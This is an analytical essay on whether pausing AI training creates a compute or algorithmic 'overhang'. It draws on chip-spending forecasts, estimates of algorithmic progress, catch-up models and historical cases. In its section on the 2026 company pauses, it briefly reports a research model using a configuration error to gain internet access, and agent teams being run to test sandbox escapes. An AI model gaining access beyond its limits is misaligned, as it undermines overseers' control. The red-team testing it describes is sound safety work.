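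A loss of confidence might reduce spending on AI chips, especially in later years. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its estimates of that spending by 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030, Asianet Newsable reports. Newman thought the cuts were too large, but said the reasons for them included slower growth at leading AI developers and tighter financing. The cuts were deepest for the years for which companies have ordered the least, as we would expect given the lead times. SemiAnalysis still expected spending in 2030 to be more than double its estimate for 2026.

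New investment is also vulnerable because companies increasingly borrow to pay for it. Bank of America estimated that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and end up about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps, waiting to see what one generation of models earns before paying for the next. A ban on larger runs would delay the models that are supposed to justify the next step.

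Investors' reactions would depend on how long they expected the pause to last. Unlike an indefinite ban, a pause with a fixed end date gives companies a reason to keep ordering chips, because a company that expects to resume training in 24 months has to start building well before then.

### Would computation keep getting cheaper?

One reader of the 2023 post calculated that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause. The reader assumed three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards in three years, each four times as good as the last. The estimate is probably far too high, because it applies the improvement from a single generation, measured on running models, to every year. With the 2.5-year doubling time that Belrose used, the same money would buy 2.3 times as much compute after three years.

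A commenter on an AI Impacts post expected compute to keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI paused. In 2023 there was good reason to think so, because Nvidia also designed chips for video games and would have kept improving them. But data centres brought in about 93% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. A collapse in AI investment would now hurt its research budget far more, although designs already in development would probably still reach the market.

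A fall in demand could also make chips cheaper. Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was 74.8%, so it could have halved its prices and still covered its production costs. If it did that during a pause, buyers could spend half as much and get as many chips as before. In late 2026, however, prices were rising, and Nvidia planned to revise them to recover the rising cost of components.

### Two 24-month pauses compared

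In the LessWrong exchange, yams argued that people can't judge an overhang without working out the numbers for a specific pause. The example below compares two 24-month pauses. It assumes that compute was doubling every six months before each pause and that no chips wear out.

In one pause scenario, customer demand keeps investment growing and compute keeps doubling every six months. In the other, companies finish the projects they have begun but place no new orders. Those projects are assumed to sustain the same growth rate for 12 months, after which the stock of compute stays constant.

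| Months since the pause began | Compute if orders continue | Compute if new orders stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 6 | 2× | 2× |
| 12 | 4× | 4× |
| 18 | 8× | 4× |
| 24 | 16× | 4× |

If companies keep ordering chips during the pause, they end it with four times as much compute as if they had stopped, and the gap widens afterwards. Companies that start ordering again in month 24 must wait another 12 months for delivery, so in month 36 they have only 4 times their original compute, compared with 64 times if they had kept ordering. This delay is one reason a reader of the 2023 post preferred holding back chip factories, as some treaty proposals would, to holding back training runs. If a large factory opens five years late, nobody can quickly make up the lost production.

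The final stock depends heavily on how long the committed projects last. If they provide *L* months of growth, up to 24, the stock ends at 2^(*L*/6) times its original size, which is 2 times for 6 months and 8 times for 18. If Newman is right about 2027 and most of 2028, *L* is about 20 months for a pause starting at the end of 2026, and the stock grows about 10-fold even with no new orders.

But doubling every six months is probably too fast for the total stock. It is close to the growth rate of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI put at about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total compute stock was growing only about 2.2-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while if developers give them a larger share of their chips. At 2.2-fold a year, compute grows 4.8-fold over the pause if orders continue, and 2.2-fold if they stop after 12 months of committed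 growth.

Not all of that compute would be available for training when the pause ended. If customer demand drives the chip orders, customers will be using many of the new chips. Suppose developers have 1 unit of compute before the pause and use half of it for training. If they have 16 units 24 months later and customers occupy three quarters of them, 4 units are available for training, which is 8 times the original 0.5. Developers could take more chips from customers for the few weeks or months of a large run, but they would lose the revenue from those chips.

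## Do unused algorithms build up as well?

If researchers find better methods during a pause, the chips that have piled up can do more work when the pause ends. The earlier example included a doubling of efficiency during a 12-month pause in the final jump. That is correct only if developers couldn't use the better methods until the pause was over.

### Used gains and stored gains

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and researchers then discover how to train equally good models with a third of the compute. Developers can use the discovery in their next permitted run to produce a model as good as one that would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Discoveries like this let capability keep rising under the cap, which makes the cap less effective. Developers already have this gain when the cap ends, so the jump in capability at that point comes only from larger runs.

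A method adds to the overhang only if the restraint keeps developers from benefiting from it. The rules might forbid the method, as could happen to published methods under Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Researchers might have tried it only on small models, so nobody knows whether it works in large ones. Or it might be useful only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of training models to reason at length before they answer, which would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 but became important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a cap had kept every developer at GPT-2's size, someone might have published the idea years before anyone could benefit from it.

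Developers can also get more out of a model they have already trained. They can write better prompts, connect the model to a search engine, or give it scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. They can also train it further, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. This is called post-training, and the much larger run before it is called pre-training. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, a single improvement made after pre-training has usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. For the first reasoning models, the gain on some science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using about 10 times as much training compute.

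Under a cap on training runs, developers could still do most of this and would have a strong commercial reason to, so most of these gains would be used during the pause. The main exception is post-training that takes a lot of compute, which a cap could block if it counted pre-training and post-training together.

### How fast do methods improve?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which a given model size and amount of data count for more each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), so efficiency rose by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 3, each year. This estimate covers pre-training only.

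A later estimate covers more abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much the score rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With their central values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, the factor is about 6 a year.

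This result is very sensitive to *k*, which has to be estimated from models that differ in compute but use the same methods. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama. The estimated gain is about 4 times a year using the Llama 2 models and about 20 times using the Llama 3.1 models. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50 times.

The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on an index of AI performance, it identifies the first model to reach the score, and then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. In data from 2023 to 2025, the compute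 needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the scores, or by a factor of about 60 in a weighted average. The team's overall estimate for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, while the two later ones include some of its benefits but little of the compute used for it. Recent models therefore appear to have needed less compute than they did. Developers also increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

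Matching an existing model is also easier than building the first one. A developer catching up knows the goal is achievable, and can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. MIRI's analysis includes distilled models, while the main estimate of 6 times a year excludes models known to be distilled.

Single models can also have a large effect on the estimated rate. The full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates ranging from 2 times a year to about 30,000 times a year, depending on the score. The series with the highest rate begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week.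 Without Grok 3 and one other disputed model, the weighted average falls to 44 times a year, but the median is still 16.

Better data may explain much of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The post roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Developers can use better data in runs of any size, so under a cap they would use most of that gain straight away.

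Epoch AI's essay puts the rate at about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But none of these figures directly measures how much a frontier developer could gain by applying stored methods, which is what matters most for an overhang. The catch-up rate is a particularly poor guide because distillation lets a small model approach the level of a larger one, but doesn't take the frontier beyond what the larger model can do. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, also notes that methods may improve faster at reproducing old capabilities than at producing new ones.

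The catch-up rate matters more for enforcement. If the compute needed to match today's best model falls 16-fold in a year, many more developers will soon be able to match that model without exceeding a fixed cap. Even this rate would probably decline during a long pause, because nobody would be training stronger models for others to copy.

### Three years at each rate

Small differences between yearly rates become very large over several years. The table shows what each rate would mean for a three-year pause, assuming that available compute doubles every six months and so grows 64-fold. The last three columns show the jump when the pause ends, as a multiple of training compute.

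| Gain per year | Gain after 3 years | Jump if all of it was used | Jump if half was stored | Jump if all of it was stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 64× | 333× | 1,728× |
| 6× | 216× | 64× | 941× | 13,824× |
| 16× | 4,096× | 64× | 4,096× | 262,144× |

If compute has grown by a factor of *H* and efficiency by a factor of *A*, and a share *s* of the efficiency gain is stored, the jump is *H* × *A*^*s*. Efficiency gains multiply, so storing half of a 27-fold gain means storing a factor of √27, or about 5.2.

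If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, compute and efficiency together improve 1,728-fold over the three-year pause, regardless of how much of that gain developers can use before it ends. If they use every new method immediately, they get a 27-fold gain during the pause and a 64-fold gain at the end. If they can't use any new methods, they get the full 1,728-fold gain at the end. A rule that stops developers from using new methods therefore limits capability more during the pause but causes a larger jump when it ends.

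The bottom row is an extreme case because it applies a catch-up rate to the frontier. All three rows assume that efficiency keeps improving at its old rate after training runs stop growing.

### Does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could slow algorithmic progress as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress:

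d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder further improvements become to find. While *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*.

They combined this equation with the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. They estimated that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, based on OpenAI's projection that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028.

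The model assumes that compute is the only thing limiting research, so adding millions of AI researchers would make no difference. This rules out a "software-only singularity", a software-driven intelligence explosion in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more chips. An appendix adds human researchers to the model, and halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI suddenly supplied much more labour.

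The equation also implies that progress would slow gradually if experimental compute stopped growing. Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is tripling each year when a pause begins, which is a continuous growth rate of 1.1 a year. A fixed amount of compute then adds the same amount to *A* every year, so after three years efficiency would be 1 + 3 × 1.1, or 4.3 times its level at the start of the pause, compared with 27 times if it had kept tripling. It would be about 7 times if β were 0.5, and 2.8 times if β were 2.

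However, a cap on the size of training runs wouldn't hold experimental compute constant. If developers kept getting more chips, they could run more experiments below the cap, and might even shift chips they had been saving for a larger run to research. Algorithmic progress could then continue at its old rate or speed up, according to the model. To slow it, governments would have to limit the total compute available for research.

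The evidence for the model is limited. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did other things that could have driven progress, such as the number of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues found that, among models trained with the same methods, time horizons rise with training compute roughly as they assumed. That supports the link between training compute and capability, but doesn't test whether experimental compute is what produces better algorithms. According to Epoch AI, better data probably explains why capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little.

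### Methods that work better in larger runs

The model treats all experimental compute alike, whether researchers use it for one big experiment or a thousand small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found reasons to think that the size of experiments matters. They trained small language models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each method saved. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the individual gains gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold. A stock of untested methods could likewise save much less compute together than their separate gains suggest.

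Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023 was less than 100-fold. The 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over those years. Most of the gap seems to come from methods that save more compute as models grow.

The most important of these is the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the scale of 2023, the total gain from all innovations was about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

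Some of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress is therefore the result of larger training runs. Suppose the transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM in a small run and 100 times as efficient in a large one. If developers switch to transformers in small runs and then move to large ones without changing the algorithm, measured efficiency rises another 10-fold relative to the LSTM but stays the same relative to the first transformer.

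A cap would stop this source of measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. If so, three years at the capped scale might bring much less than a 27-fold gain. The lost progress wouldn't all return as an extra jump when the cap ended, because developers already use transformers and the 64-fold growth in compute includes the benefit of training a larger one.

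A new method discovered during the pause could make the jump bigger if its advantage grew with compute. According to figures that Epoch AI quotes from the study, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3 times to 26 times as compute increased 30-fold. If a new method improved as steeply, a run 64 times larger would multiply its advantage by about 5.7. Developers would have used the smaller advantage during the pause, but they would get the additional factor of 5.7 only with the larger run. However, the study found only two important changes of this kind in eleven years, and the transformer was the more scale-dependent one.

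These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extended the trend to the 2023 scale, which is around 10,000 times larger. They also didn't run experiments on data quality or cover the reasoning models that came later. Gains from those sources could depend on scale either less or more than the gains they measured.

A cap on run size could also prevent researchers from recognising good methods, because a method that pays off only in large models may look mediocre in small ones. Other methods work well in small models but fail in large ones, as an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has reported. After a long cap, developers would not know which of their promising methods work at scale. Finding out would probably take several trial runs, which would spread the jump over a longer period.

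### How much compute do new ideas need?

A cap on the largest training runs probably wouldn't stop researchers from inventing new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the research that introduced each one. About half would still have been possible if each researcher had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. A quarter needed almost no computation, though some of those required many chips for a short time. The transformer was developed on eight chips with about a hundredth of the combined capacity of eight H100s.

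Such limits are far stricter than a ban on runs larger than today's, because they cover all of a researcher's computing. A cap at the frontier would still have allowed every innovation on the list. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Caps may have more effect in future, because the compute used to develop a typical innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level could slow research, but it would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

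The estimates leave out failed experiments, most of the later work of checking that a method works at scale, and innovations that companies keep secret. But the original experiments may have used more compute than necessary, since researchers with less of it would use it more carefully. Counting innovations also doesn't show how much each one mattered. The Chinchilla correction, one of the two changes that mattered most at scale, took many expensive training runs to discover.

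Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because inventing a method can take little compute even when proving its value in a large model takes a lot. For example, if a cap had taken effect soon after the transformer was invented, researchers would have known about the design and used it in small models, but they would not have gained most of its eventual advantage.

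### What if research stops too?

Governments could keep methods from piling up by restricting algorithmic research as well as large training runs. But that would leave more easy improvements for an AI to find, which is the danger Alexander described. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple model to show how this could make takeoff faster.

In that model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level. If a research pause leaves software 100 times less efficient than it would otherwise have been at takeoff, investment and hardware must make up the difference before takeoff can start. That 100-fold software gain is then still available when takeoff begins. The post therefore favours using up software gains early, particularly through scaffolding.

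The post's author chose several of the numbers arbitrarily, and the model assumes that AI systems can find new methods much faster than people can and that a lack of compute for experiments won't slow them down. If Whitfill and colleagues are right about compute, AI systems would find the undiscovered methods more slowly. A ban on research would also avoid the most sudden kind of jump, in which developers apply years of published methods to a much larger training run on the day the pause ends.

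## Does progress catch up after a pause?

Unused chips and methods make fast progress possible after a pause, but they don't guarantee it. A pause leads to a jump only if developers quickly make up the lost progress.

### Two models of a restart

Stein-Perlman's 2023 post for AI Impacts describes two simple models of progress after a pause. In the catch-up model, developers return to the underlying path of progress. In the old-rate model, they resume from where they stopped and move no faster than before. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two but didn't know where.

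We can measure capability in months of normal progress since the pause began. Without a pause, capability reaches 12 after one year and 24 after two. With a one-year pause, it is still 0 when the pause ends. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which developers progress at twice the normal speed until they catch up with the no-pause path.

| Months since the pause began | No pause | Immediate return | Twice the old speed | Old speed |
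|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (restart) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 24 |

If a pause lasts *P* months and developers then move at *r* times their old speed, the gap shrinks by *r* − 1 months of progress every month. They rejoin the old path after

*P* / (*r* − 1) months

If AI progress resumes at 1.5 times its old speed after a one-year pause, it takes two years to catch up to where it would have been without the pause. At twice the old speed it takes one year, and at three times the old speed it takes six months. If progress resumes at its old speed, it never catches up.

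How quickly a company catches up after a pause also affects how much it loses by pausing alone. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months, so the rival draws level. If the company then jumps straight to where it would have been without the pause, it regains its whole lead, but if it only resumes at its old speed, the lead is gone. Opponents of a pause therefore can't easily claim both that it would create a large overhang and that the leading company would permanently lose its lead, because catching up quickly makes the overhang more serious and the loss of the lead less so. The company could still lose customers and staff during the pause.

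### What would slow the return

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker a model trained with that much compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been only a little weaker, compute matters most, and a developer with enough chips could make up for a pause in a single run. A much weaker model would mean that progress also depended on what developers learned after 2018.

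Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that a developer limited to 2018 methods would have been at a large disadvantage. If efficiency triples every year, five years of better methods are equivalent to 243 times as much compute. But the transformer already existed in 2018, and much of the measured gain came from using it in larger runs, so the real disadvantage would have been smaller. The developer would still have lacked better data and Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and training data. During a pause in large runs, researchers could keep improving data and methods, but they would learn much less about how very large models behave.

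A run 16 times as large as any before it is also a new engineering problem. The chips that arrived during the pause may be in several data centres, some designed for serving customers, and a developer would need fast connections between them to train one model. Larger clusters also have more frequent breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has about 5 failures a day and a cluster of 160,000 has about 88. Software that can handle 5 failures a day may not be able to handle 88. Developers could do some of this work in advance, since a cap on the total compute of a run wouldn't stop them from testing a huge cluster for a few hours.

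Even if developers restart immediately and without problems, they need time to produce a new model. If the first large training run lasts three months, and further training and testing take another three, the model appears half a year after the pause ends. Capability would therefore jump later than compute, and governments would have some warning if developers had to report large runs.

Developers would also miss the models they had skipped. Stein-Perlman described several ways in which AI progress feeds on itself:

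- AI tools help researchers work faster.
- Sales of better models pay for the next training run.
- New capabilities attract investors and talented staff.
- People who use chatbots produce data that developers can train on.

A pause interrupts all of these to some extent. But an alarming new model might lead governments or companies to slow down, and a pause postpones that alarm. Stein-Perlman thought the feedback speeds up progress overall, which makes a full catch-up less realistic. The loss depends on the type of pause. If a rule stops only the release of new models, developers can still learn from training them, but they earn nothing from them and collect no data from customers.

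One of his readers thought a cap might instead improve the methods available at the restart. If researchers couldn't expect twice as much compute next year, they would look for ways to manage with what they had instead of ways to use the extra. Some of the methods they found might also work in larger runs, which could put developers ahead of where they would have been without the cap. Stein-Perlman doubted this because he saw no reason for developers to neglect such valuable methods without a cap. The reader replied that developers prefer small improvements that are likely to succeed over big ones that probably won't, but neither of them had evidence from inside the companies.

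### Sudden and gradual endings

Catch-up growth also depends on how a restraint ends. Stein-Perlman described several ways a cap on training compute could end suddenly. The government might let it expire, or a court might find it illegal. A government might also repeal it because a rival country seemed to be pulling ahead, much as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the United States in 1957. Such a repeal would probably produce the fastest restart, since the government would be urging developers on and perhaps paying them.

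Suppose a cap on the size of training runs stays fixed for 24 months while the compute available for the largest run doubles every six months. If the government then removes the cap all at once, developers can immediately do a run 16 times as large as before. If it instead raises the cap 4-fold straight away and 4-fold again every six months, the largest permitted run is 4 times its original size in month 24, 16 times in month 30 and 64 times in month 36. Supply has also grown 64-fold by month 36, so the cap no longer limits developers. Both policies allow the same largest run 12 months after the pause, but the gradual one lets developers and regulators study two smaller models first.

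A government could also let the cap double only every six months, which would in effect force developers to resume at their old rate. The cap would rise no faster than supply, so the 16-fold gap would never close. Stein-Perlman recommended that anyone proposing a cap plan what comes after it, ideally a cap that rises gradually or a system of safety audits for training runs.

If one developer evades a cap, only that developer can jump ahead, and others may not find out until the model is finished. Evasion is harder when the cap is high, because few organisations have enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, while many could manage 10²⁰. A fixed cap becomes harder to enforce as chips spread. If only one country has a cap, its companies may move abroad or foreign developers may overtake them. The frontier then keeps advancing elsewhere, so there is less lost progress to catch up on worldwide. Widespread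 small violations would also reduce the overhang, since developers would be using some of the extra compute all along.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied pauses in other technologies for AI Impacts, expected that bans would rarely end suddenly and completely. Legislators usually have more reason to pass rules than to repeal them. When a temporary ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, and the industry that opposes it has probably become poorer. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the halt.

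Heninger also cited a 2023 preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff on US state referendums with close results. The chance that a policy remained in force fell to about 40% over a few decades and then stayed there. Most of these policies eventually ended, but usually not within the one or two years that people mean by a short pause. A long ban would let a larger overhang build up and would also have more time to collapse.

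### Heninger's search for earlier cases

Heninger looked for cases in which an outside event, such as a war or a new law, stopped a technology from improving while one of its main inputs kept improving. Examples of such inputs are engines for cars and steel for large structures. A case counted as an overhang only if the technology then improved faster than before and moved back towards its old trend because of the better input. He excluded pauses with a technical cause, because a surge after a technology stalls on a hard step is little evidence of what would happen after a ban.

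He used two datasets. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track how the cost and output of a technology changed over time. An earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological jumps provided 21 case studies, mostly of record performances. He examined several hundred graphs in total for a steady rise, a pause and a rapid return to trend, and investigated the cause wherever he found that pattern. Separately, he considered products that governments had banned and later legalised.

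The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers raised it steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and there was little progress after that until 1963. Then the record rose extremely fast for two years and almost reached the trend line that Heninger had fitted to the years 1920 to 1940, before another pause began.

Better engines explain the surge. During and after the war, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Heninger thought progress would have been smoother if the record had mattered more, because someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner. Even the most expensive of these cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. AI developers have far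 more money. Under a legal cap they couldn't use it to start early, but the money might make their restart faster.

Other cases looked similar but had different causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled because moving from the third generation to the fourth required three changes at once instead of the usual one, and then it returned to its trend. Particle accelerators improved in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and switched to another.

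American Prohibition (1920–1933) fits the definition better, since industry kept improving while alcohol was illegal. Heninger found no good data on production costs before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, so consumption shows no sign of a sudden fall in price, but this evidence is weak because habits and incomes had also changed.

Heninger also considered nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of looser rules hope they would cut building costs about 10-fold. If costs had returned to the old trend, they would have fallen a million-fold. But that trend comes from only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and Heninger doubted that it would have lasted. A reader pointed out that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The reader expected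 growth under looser rules to be slow at first, because the industry had lost its workers and factories, and then to speed up.

After Heninger published the study, readers discussed naval treaties. The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 nearly halted battleship construction by the great powers, and the treaty limits ended in 1936. One reader looked instead at American aircraft carriers, counting a small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one. By this count, the fleet grew more than 8-fold, from 7.3 carriers at the start of World War II to 61.2 in 1945. The reader saw this as a clear case of overhang because aircraft had improved greatly while the treaties were in force.

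Heninger looked up the total tonnage of several navies. The figures seemed to show a surge for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then convinced him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some figures appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10. Heninger also thought that a navy's size mainly reflects how much the country spends on it in response to events abroad. The blogger added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the treaties or the war, it wouldn't have had more than 30 full-sized ones in 1945.

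Heninger concluded that other technologies offered no good examples of overhang. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all. He expected this partly because a ban would dispel the excitement that new technologies depend on. Investors could return quickly once it ended, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to replace. He still considered an overhang plausible and worth worrying about.

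Of the several hundred graphs Heninger searched, only those where progress paused for an outside reason while an input kept improving can show whether catch-up growth follows. He reported that many of the graphs contained pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but didn't say how many of them met both conditions. He described only a few cases in detail, and one of them shows partial catch-up. His search is good evidence that overhangs are uncommon in the history of technology, but much weaker evidence about what happens after a pause like the one people propose for AI, because such pauses are uncommon too.

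### Is computing power a special case?

A reader of the AI Impacts post raised the main objection to Heninger's comparison, arguing that most technologies advance through research into the technology itself. If that research stops, nothing accumulates, and engineers later resume where they left off. AI may depend more on compute, which the reader expected to keep getting cheaper even if frontier AI paused.

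Heninger partly answered this in the study by pointing out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips, so a pause in AI would also slow progress in the chips it depends on. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine makers kept improving their products no matter what happened to the record.

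This only partly answers the objection. The land speed record, which came closest to catch-up growth, also had an input that improved independently. AI would resemble that case more if customers kept buying chips to run existing models, and less if investment collapsed. Another reader thought Heninger should have looked at AI's own past, in which researchers with better hardware had often quickly beaten earlier results by trying methods the old machines couldn't handle. Those advances show that new compute can bring fast progress, but they didn't follow a ban, so they can't show how well developers would restart after one.

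### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026. OpenAI's first pause became public on 18 August, when Heath reported that the company was moving resources to safety. According to OpenAI's September statement, *Path to Astra*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

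The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, and resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training restarted with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI expected to need further pauses as new problems appeared, according to *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

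Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pre-training of the company's next model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which he attributes the delay to the need for better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

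Anthropic continued much of its other work. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, customers could still use its existing models, though the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. Smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for some but not all of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). His prediction therefore fell between Stein-Perlman's two models.

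None of these pauses was long enough to create much of an overhang. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 4% in 11 days, 5% in two weeks and 17% in six weeks. Each pause also affected only one company, while its rivals kept working and its suppliers had little reason to change their plans.

We can't tell from later releases whether either company caught up. By early December OpenAI was offering its Astra and Sol 6.2 models to more developers, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). But nobody outside OpenAI knows when those models would have been ready without the pauses, and a company may do much of the training months before a release. A two-week difference is also hard to distinguish from ordinary delays.

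Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. These came out before the postponed run was due to restart, so they can't show how quickly the company makes up the time. The same post quotes Amodei on an earlier delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That delay was in releasing a finished model, so it doesn't show how fast a developer progresses after it stops training.

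The delayed run might eventually provide some evidence, but outsiders would have trouble interpreting it. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin the run. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, which makes the delay more credible. But outsiders don't know when the model would otherwise have been finished, so they can't work out how much of the six weeks the company recovers.

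## Which assumptions about takeoff decide whether speeding up helps?

Speeding up AI development now uses up some of the room for later growth, which might slow takeoff, but it also brings dangerous AI closer. How much takeoff slows depends partly on whether spending on training can still rise steeply when that AI arrives.

### The limit on spending

Developers can enlarge a training run by spending more on it or by getting more computation for each dollar. Spending can rise much faster than chips improve, but at some point the leading developer reaches the limit of what it can or will spend. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, calls the period before that point the "ramp-up". Afterwards, training compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper, and a little because the world economy grows.

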